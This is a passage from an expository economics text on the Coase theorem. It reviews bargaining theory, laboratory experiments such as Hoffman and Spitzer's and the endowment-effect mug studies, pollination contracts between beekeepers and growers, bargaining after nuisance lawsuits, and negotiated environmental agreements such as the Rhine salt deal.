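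The outcome is efficient once the weapon exists, but the payments give others a reason to build one. A fourth country that expected the same payments would spend up to 18 on a weapon it never meant to use, and all of that spending would be wasted. The same problem arises with the factory built to collect the neighbour's payment.

The threat also has to be believable. If A refused, the seller might decide that handing the weapon to B was not worth the trouble. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to the announced plan, and accept that the results may differ if the seller cannot. Their account of Ukraine is suggestive but not a test of the model. One estimate put the cost of maintaining a working arsenal at more than $5 billion a year, which was reason enough to dismantle it.

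The result is no longer efficient when buyers have private information. Suppose there are two buyers, and each privately knows what the object is worth to them and how much harm their owning it would do to the other. All four numbers are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. The seller earns the most by selling to the buyer with the higher value if that value is above 3/4, and otherwise keeping the object. A buyer whose value is below 3/4 never gets the object but still pays 3/8, because paying reduces the other buyer's chance of getting it from 1 to 1/4.

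The seller cannot take account of the actual harm, because the harm a buyer does to someone else doesn't affect what that buyer is willing to pay. If the buyer with the higher value values the object at 0.8 and would do 0.9 of harm, the sale goes ahead and joint surplus falls by 0.1. If that buyer's value is 0.7 and the harm would be only 0.1, the seller keeps the object and a gain of 0.6 is lost.

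### Side payments between learning programs

In all these models, people know their own payoffs. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who have to learn theirs by trial and error over many rounds. The first player's choice, like the factory's output, affects both players, while the second player's choice affects only the second player. Without payments, a first player who learns well settles on whatever is best for that player alone, which in the factory example wastes 4 in every round. If the second player can offer a payment for a particular action before each round, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The second player has to discover that 4 units is the best output and that a payment of about 4 is enough to bring it about. The proof assumes that the first player learns to take whichever option pays best given the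 current offer, so it does not cover a player who turns down good offers to attract better ones, like a cattle-raiser with an oversized herd.

In 2023 Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell added formal contracts to games between reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn from rewards. One program proposes a binding rule for transferring rewards in certain situations, and the rule takes effect only if the others accept it. They proved that the equilibria are efficient if the programs can observe everything relevant and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. Jackson and Wilkie's players needed nobody's consent, which is how Ann could cancel Ben's promise.

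## What happened when people could bargain

Theorists have traced failed bargains to hidden information and to parties who stay out of negotiations or make threats. Real people may also care about fairness, dislike their neighbors, or grow attached to what they own. Researchers have investigated how much this matters by watching students bargain in laboratories, studying contracts between beekeepers and fruit growers, and asking lawyers what their clients did after a trial.

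### Paying someone to choose a number

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer published the best-known laboratory test of the Coase theorem in 1982. McAdams (1998) describes the design in a review of legal experiments. Two students, A and B, sat together with a table of payoffs in dollars. A coin flip made one the "controller", who could choose any number in the table without the other's consent.

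| Number | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 6 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

A controller who ignored the other student would choose 6 if he were A and 0 if he were B. But the other student could offer a side payment, and the experimenters enforced any written agreement between the two. If A is the controller, moving from 6 to 1 costs A 7 and gives B 10 more, so a payment between 7 and 10 leaves both better off. If B is the controller, moving from 0 to 1 costs B 2 and gives A 4 more. The Coase theorem therefore predicts that the pair will agree on 1 in both cases.

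Of the 24 pairs who saw the whole table, 23 chose the number with the largest total payoff. Of the 20 pairs in which the students saw only their own payoffs but could tell each other what they were, 19 did the same. Groups of three with full information succeeded in 27 of 29 decisions. Groups of three with limited information and two controllers, where the lower of the controllers' two numbers took effect, did worst, succeeding in 9 of 15. About nine in ten of all 114 decisions were efficient.

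Hoffman and Spitzer had no comparison group that was unable to bargain, so they could not be sure that bargaining caused this success. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee added such a group in 1985. When they ruled out side payments, none of their 12 pairs chose the number with the largest total. With side payments and a single controller, 15 of 17 pairs did.

### Controllers who shared equally

The students divided the money less predictably. A controller in A's position can get 11 by refusing every offer, so an agreement should leave A with at least 11 of the 14. Yet in more than half of the 114 decisions, the students split the money equally or came within a dollar of doing so. A controller in A's position who takes 7 gives up at least 4, which no one who cared only about money would do.

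The equal splits also weaken the evidence for efficiency. Two people who intend to share equally will both want the largest total, whoever holds the right. They can agree on number 1 without comparing an offer with what they could get by refusing it. Coase's cattle-raiser and farmer do make that comparison.

Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that the students thought a coin flip was too arbitrary a reason for one person to get more. In 1985 they let some students win the controller's position in a simple game, and told some of the controllers that they had "earned" it. Without that statement, 61 per cent of the splits were nearly equal. Among controllers who heard it, the share was 50 per cent for those who had won a coin flip and 32 per cent for those who had won the game. More than 90 per cent of the pairs still chose the efficient number.

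Raising the stakes also made people less generous. McAdams reports that when Harrison and McKee raised the gain from agreement from $1 to $2, generous splits fell from 9 of 15 to 1 of 9. Practice had a similar effect. Some students first bargained under a rule that required both to agree, and then took turns as sole controllers. In 13 of these 17 later bargains, the controller received at least as much as they could have had alone. The samples are small, but they suggest that the equal splits came partly from low stakes and unfamiliar rights. A firm that has paid for a pollution permit is unlikely to share its value so freely.

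### More people, worse tastes and longer contracts

In *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, Hoffman and Spitzer (1986) extended the design to groups of up to 20. According to McAdams, 93 per cent of 445 decisions were efficient, and in groups of 10 and 20 the figure was 98 per cent. Limited information reduced efficiency only slightly, from 94 to 91 per cent.

The experiment is weak evidence against the theories in which large groups fail, because it removed most of the causes of failure in those theories. The experimenters had already brought everyone together, so nobody could stay away and benefit from a deal that others had paid for. The sums were small and the students could talk freely, which gave them little reason to lie about their payoffs. McKelvey and Page, and the history of the oil fields, show that people can do much worse when they have private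 information to hide.

In 1987, Don Coursey joined Hoffman and Spitzer to test bargaining over a physical nuisance. Student A might have to hold a very bitter liquid in the mouth for 20 seconds. A received $10 either way, while B received $20 if A tasted the liquid and nothing otherwise. In a separate experiment, people had valued avoiding the taste at about $4 on average, so the efficient outcome was for A to taste it, with B paying A if necessary. A tasted the liquid in all 22 pairs where B had the right to decide, and in 16 of the 18 where A could have refused.

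Stewart Schwab got less encouraging results in 1988 from students who negotiated labour contracts covering wages, holidays, noise and the company's right to move work elsewhere. Only about 20 per cent of 108 contracts captured every available gain. Schwab also varied what would happen if a contract did not mention relocation. This did not significantly change how often the students agreed on the efficient relocation clause, but the side the rule favoured got a better contract overall. The students were bargaining for grades instead of money, so some may not have tried very hard. People who can settle one issue well may also have trouble trading off four.

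Deryugina and colleagues cite a 2007 statistical analysis of many such experiments, which found that transaction costs and time limits made efficient agreements less likely, while information and talking face to face made them more likely. In *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, Bar-Gill and Engel (2016) tested whether people needed clear rights at all. Either party could block a deal and have the experimenter take the disputed good away for minimal compensation. Property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency.

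Hoffman and Spitzer thought their results justified presuming that people would bargain successfully over nuisances such as dog kennels and funeral parlours. McAdams objects that the students in their experiments had come to a room to bargain, were invited to do so, and were given a form for the agreement. Someone who lives beside a noisy kennel may never think of offering the owner money. The experiments are good evidence of what happens once people begin to negotiate, but they provide almost no evidence of how often people begin.

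### Mugs that stayed where they were

Most of these students bargained over money, and a dollar is worth the same to anyone who holds it. But how much people value clean air or quiet may depend on whether they already have it. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) used ordinary objects to test whether people value something more once they own it.

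In one experiment, 22 of 44 Cornell students received a coffee mug that cost about $6 in the university shop. Owners named the lowest price they would accept, and the others named the highest price they would pay. The experimenters then found the price at which supply equalled demand and carried out the trades. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about half should have gone to students who liked them less than the typical student did, so about 11 should have been sold.

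The students traded 4 mugs in the first round and 1, 2 and 2 in the next three. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

Confusion and trading costs do not explain this well. The same students had just used the same procedure to trade tokens, which the experimenters would buy back from each student for a different sum. The predicted number of trades was again 11 per round, and the students made 12, 11 and 10.

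Wealth is not the explanation either. Another experiment added a group of "choosers", who owned no mug but could choose to receive either a mug or money. Choosers and owners faced the same decision, since both would go home with a mug or cash. Yet the median owner valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the $2.87 the median buyer would pay. Kahneman and colleagues called this the *endowment effect* and attributed it to loss aversion, meaning that giving something up hurts more than getting it pleases.

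The effect undermines the invariance claim. Suppose the factory's neighbour would pay 4 to prevent one more unit of output but demand 8 to permit it, roughly the ratio for the mugs. The owner's marginal profit is still 12 − 2q.

| | Factory may pollute | Neighbour may forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Value the neighbour puts on one unit of harm | 4 | 8 |
| Bargaining stops when | 12 − 2q = 4 | 12 − 2q = 8 |
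| Output | 4 | 2 |

The entitlement now determines output even though bargaining is free and the neighbour's wealth has no effect. Both outcomes are Pareto-efficient, but we cannot use joint surplus to decide which is better, because the ranking depends on the value used for harm. If harm is 4 per unit, joint surplus is 16 at the higher output and 12 at the lower. If harm is 8 per unit, it is 0 at the higher output and 4 at the lower.

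Coase's reasoning depends on people treating a payment they miss like a bill, as the cattle-raiser did with the third steer. Farnsworth, in *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)*, uses an overbooked flight to illustrate the difficulty. Perhaps few passengers would accept $200 to wait two hours, but many would probably also refuse to pay $200 to keep their seats.

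### Doubts about the mugs

Later experimenters questioned how general the effect is. In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler gave their subjects training, paid practice rounds and anonymity, and the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared. They concluded that misunderstandings about the procedure had caused it. But when Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the test in 2011, they again found no gap for mugs but still found one for lottery tickets. John List had also found that experienced traders of sports cards were much more willing than novices to swap an item they had just received. The effect may therefore be weak among firms that trade every day. Farnsworth similarly argues that ignoring forgone payments would be expensive for a company with large sums at stake.

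Most victims of smoke, however, are novices who have never sold clean air. A 2002 review by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found that selling prices were on average about three times buying prices for ordinary private goods, and about ten times for public and other non-market goods. Some of the largest gaps come from surveys in which no money changed hands, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. The cause of the gap is also still disputed. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) examines one explanation, that people judge what they get by comparing it with what they already have.

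In *Experimenting with the Coase theorem*, Mabsout and Radmard (2019) defended the theorem differently. They identified four possible explanations of the mug results and argued that only the one given by Kahneman and colleagues conflicts with the theorem. Even that conflict depends on how the theorem is stated. Deryugina and colleagues list the absence of an endowment effect among its assumptions, and on that reading the mug experiment shows only that the assumption can be false. The theorem then survives, but it doesn't help a judge who wants to know whether a ruling will affect the amount of smoke.

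### Bees for hire

Meade had assumed that apple growers and beekeepers could not charge each other. In 1973 two articles in the same issue of the *Journal of Law and Economics* reported that they did. Steven Cheung's *The Fable of the Bees* described pollination contracts in Washington State, and David Johnson's *Meade, Bees, and Externalities* also found an active market. Some agreements were oral. Written ones usually specified the number and strength of the colonies, the fee per hive, the delivery and removal dates, and the farmer's duty to protect the bees from pesticides.

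Payments could go in either direction. Farmers paid beekeepers when a crop needed bees but gave little honey. Beekeepers paid rent for the site, often in jars of honey, when the flowers gave plenty of honey and the farmer had little use for the bees. These payments correspond to the net payment in Meade's two-way example.

Cheung also found that pollination fees were lower for crops that gave more valuable honey. Competition should produce this pattern, because a beekeeper who keeps the honey will make the trip for a lower fee. But the evidence was thin. Rucker, Thurman and Burgett, in *Honey Bee Pollination Markets and the Internalization of Reciprocal Benefits* (2012), note that Cheung had one year's data from eight beekeepers, and that several of the statistical tests used only four of them.

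### What determines a pollination fee

Rucker and colleagues had 23 years of data, from surveys of beekeepers in Oregon and Washington between 1987 and 2009. In their model, bees and land together produce honey and fruit, and both outputs have constant returns to scale, as honey did in Meade's account of the unpaid factor. Competition ensures that a hive earns the same total, w, on every crop in a given part of the season. The farmer keeps the fruit and the beekeeper keeps the honey, so the fee is

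fee = w − value of the honey per hive.

If a hive has to earn $40 in all, for example, a grower whose crop gives no honey pays $40, and one whose crop gives $13 worth of honey pays $27. If the honey is worth $45, the beekeeper pays the grower $5. The table shows the average fees for some of the 12 crops in the study, in 2009 dollars.

| Crop | Honey to sell? | Average fee per hive | Range of yearly averages |
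|---|---|---|---|
| Almonds | No | $75.61 | $46.94–$150.27 |
| Cranberries | No | $45.48 | $29.05–$60.00 |
| Apples | No | $38.80 | $22.67–$49.68 |
| Blueberries | Yes | $33.18 | $21.34–$43.44 |
| Red clover | Yes | $27.07 | $9.93–$46.47 |
| Crimson clover | Yes | $8.95 | $0–$36.84 |
| Vetch | Yes | $3.11 | $0–$11.86 |

Leaving out almonds, Rucker and colleagues estimated that growers of crops without marketable honey paid about $17 more per hive than other growers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about $11 to $22. This estimate, based on 252 yearly averages, confirms Cheung's finding. But the data cover only eleven crops, which may differ in other ways, such as when they bloom.

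Pollination fees also rose over time when beekeepers' costs rose. The varroa mite, a parasite that kills bee colonies, began to cause large losses in the region around 1991. Treating a hive cost roughly $18 a year, and a typical hive went to 2.5 crops a year, so beekeepers needed about $7.20 more per crop to cover the treatment. Fees rose by about $6. When diesel prices rose by 10 per cent, the fee for almonds, which often involve a long drive to California, rose by nearly $8.

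The price of the crop had no measurable effect on the fee. Growers seem to use a fixed number of hives per acre, whatever their fruit is worth. Apple growers used about 1.3 hives per acre, and the fees came to less than 2 per cent of their revenue, so they had little reason to economise.

Almond growers came to dominate the market, using about 60 per cent of all American colonies. The average fee they paid rose from $59 in 2004 to $89 in 2005 and to nearly $140 from 2006 to 2009. Rucker and colleagues could not fully explain the jump. Some people blamed colony collapse disorder, in which most of a hive's bees disappear, but it was first reported in autumn 2006, after much of the increase. By about 2009, American beekeepers were earning around $350 million a year from pollination, while the honey they produced in 2009 was worth $208 million.

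Rucker and colleagues think their results further refute the "externality myth". The contracts refute Meade's assumption that growers and beekeepers could not charge each other. But the study measured prices, not joint surplus, and a competitive fee does not guarantee that each orchard has the right number of hives. If farm advisers recommend too many or too few hives, growers who follow the recommendation as a fixed rule will hire the wrong number even at a perfectly competitive price.

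### Why bees are easy to trade, and what the contracts leave out

Bees suit contracts much better than smoke does. Hives are easy to count, and a truck can carry 400 or 500 of them overnight to an orchard whose owner has agreed to pay. Growers who refuse to pay do not get the hives, and there are enough growers and beekeepers for either side to find another partner. The contracts also avoid a difficult measurement by letting the beekeeper keep all the honey. A farmer entitled to it would have to find out how much the bees had made during a few weeks of bloom. Colony strength is harder to check than the number of hives, but some almond growers pay according to strength after an independent inspection.

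Once the hives are in place, however, the bees may also pollinate the orchard next door.

Suppose that two growers have adjoining orchards and that half of every hive's work benefits the other's trees. Pollination from x hives is worth 60x − 5x² to each grower, and a hive costs 20. If both think only of their own trees, they might hire two hives each, because another hive would add only half a hive's work to the grower's own orchard:

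½(60 − 10x) = 20, or x = 2.

Each then gains 60. If both hired four hives, each would gain 80. But a grower whose neighbour hired four could hire none, still get two hives' worth of pollination, and gain 100.

Cheung reported that growers dealt with this through a "custom of the orchards", under which each owner was to keep or hire as many hives per acre as the neighbours did. Anyone who fell short could expect to be known as a bad neighbour and to face various inconveniences. In the example, growers who have to match each other gain or lose together, so both prefer four hives. The custom takes the place of a contract among the growers, without any payments between them. It works only if neighbours can see each other's hives and grow similar crops. Matching alone also does not determine the number of hives, since two growers who had always hired two each would be following the custom too.

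Other effects are not covered by prices or customs. A farmer who leaves rough ground for wild insects may help everyone nearby but cannot charge them for it. Mites can also spread between colonies, and a fee per hive does not make a beekeeper pay for infecting someone else's bees.

### Neighbours after a lawsuit

Coase imagined the doctor and the confectioner bargaining after the court's decision. In *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?*, Farnsworth (1999) asked the lawyers on both sides of 20 American nuisance cases what happened after judgment. The parties had not bargained in any of the cases, and none of the lawyers thought they would have if the court had decided the other way. The lawyers explained that the neighbours hated each other or did not regard their rights as something to sell.

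The courts are unlikely to have given the right to the party who valued it more in every case, leaving nothing to bargain about. Even judges who chose that party nine times out of ten would have done so in all 20 cases only about 12 per cent of the time. If one in seven pairs of such neighbours made a deal after judgment, a random sample of 20 pairs would have less than a 5 per cent chance of containing no deals.

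These neighbours were not a random sample of people with nuisance disputes, because those who get on well or like to bargain usually settle before trial. Farnsworth accepts this, but replies that Coase's own example concerned people who had fought their case to the end. The study is therefore good evidence about what follows a bitter lawsuit, but weak evidence about ordinary quarrels. The lawyers were also guessing when they described what would have happened under the opposite ruling.

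For a study published as a book in 1991, Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, about straying cattle, the problem in Coase's central example. Ranchers were liable for the damage in some areas but not in others. Farnsworth reports that neighbours talked and settled their disputes, but relied on local ideas of neighbourliness instead of starting from their legal rights. If they built the same fences under either rule, the law made no difference to the outcome, as Coase predicted, though he expected bargaining over legal rights to produce that result.

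An Illinois programme for unemployed workers provides a cleaner test because it assigned people to groups at random. In one group, a worker who found a job and kept it for four months received $500. In the other, the employer received the money. The worker and employer could have agreed to share it in either case, so the number of successful claims should have been about the same. John Donohue showed in 1989 that people were far more likely to claim the money when it belonged to the worker. Ellickson replied that transaction costs could explain the difference. For example, a worker might worry that offering an employer $500 for a job would look desperate. Whether or not that counts as a transaction cost, the result depended on who was entitled to the money, even though a deal looked easy.

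Coase recognised that if parties seldom bargain after a judgment, judges have to get the decision right themselves. His work may not help them much. When Farnsworth informally surveyed 70 American judges, three could state the Coase theorem accurately, and none thought it had ever influenced a decision.

### Where environmental bargains occur

Deryugina and colleagues looked for cases in which people had negotiated over environmental harm. They included even deals with governments and compensation for damage already done. Such cases are hard to find, partly because private deals leave few records. For example, the father of one of their colleagues offered to buy a rug for his upstairs neighbour, whose grandchild was dribbling a basketball. Nobody knows how common such offers are.

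Most of the substantial cases involved more than two parties. In 2002 American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after residents raised health concerns about ash from its power station. It paid well above market value, and all 221 residents left. Dow, Exxon, Shell and other companies have also bought homes near their plants. In these cases the polluter solved the coordination problem by approaching the residents itself. But a lone buyer has market power, so the result may not be efficient.

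The residents of Cheshire did not sue, but their lawyers threatened to, and several of the other purchases followed explosions, lawsuits or threats of lawsuits. Many disputes that look suitable for bargaining end up in court. Deryugina and colleagues think a major reason is that the parties disagree about who holds the right. The common law protects people from "unreasonable interference" with their property, for example, and a factory and its neighbour may each believe this rule favours them.

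The victims of pollution sometimes pay the polluter, but in most of these cases the money comes from governments or charities. In one agreement over the Rhine, both sides paid. A French state-owned potash company had been dumping salt in the river since 1931, which damaged farming and drinking water in the Netherlands. German and Swiss companies dumped salt too. In 1972 the four governments agreed to compensate the French company for the profits it would lose by dumping less. France paid 30 per cent and the Netherlands 34 per cent. Germany and Switzerland paid the rest because they preferred this to restricting their own companies.

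The negotiations involved considerable transaction costs, and the Netherlands at one point recalled its ambassador from France. The agreement clearly benefited the countries that signed it, but Deryugina and colleagues point out that nobody can observe how close such a bargain comes to the best possible one. By 1991, purifying water had become a worthwhile alternative to dumping less salt, so the governments revised the agreement and moved a quarter of the money to water treatment in the Netherlands.
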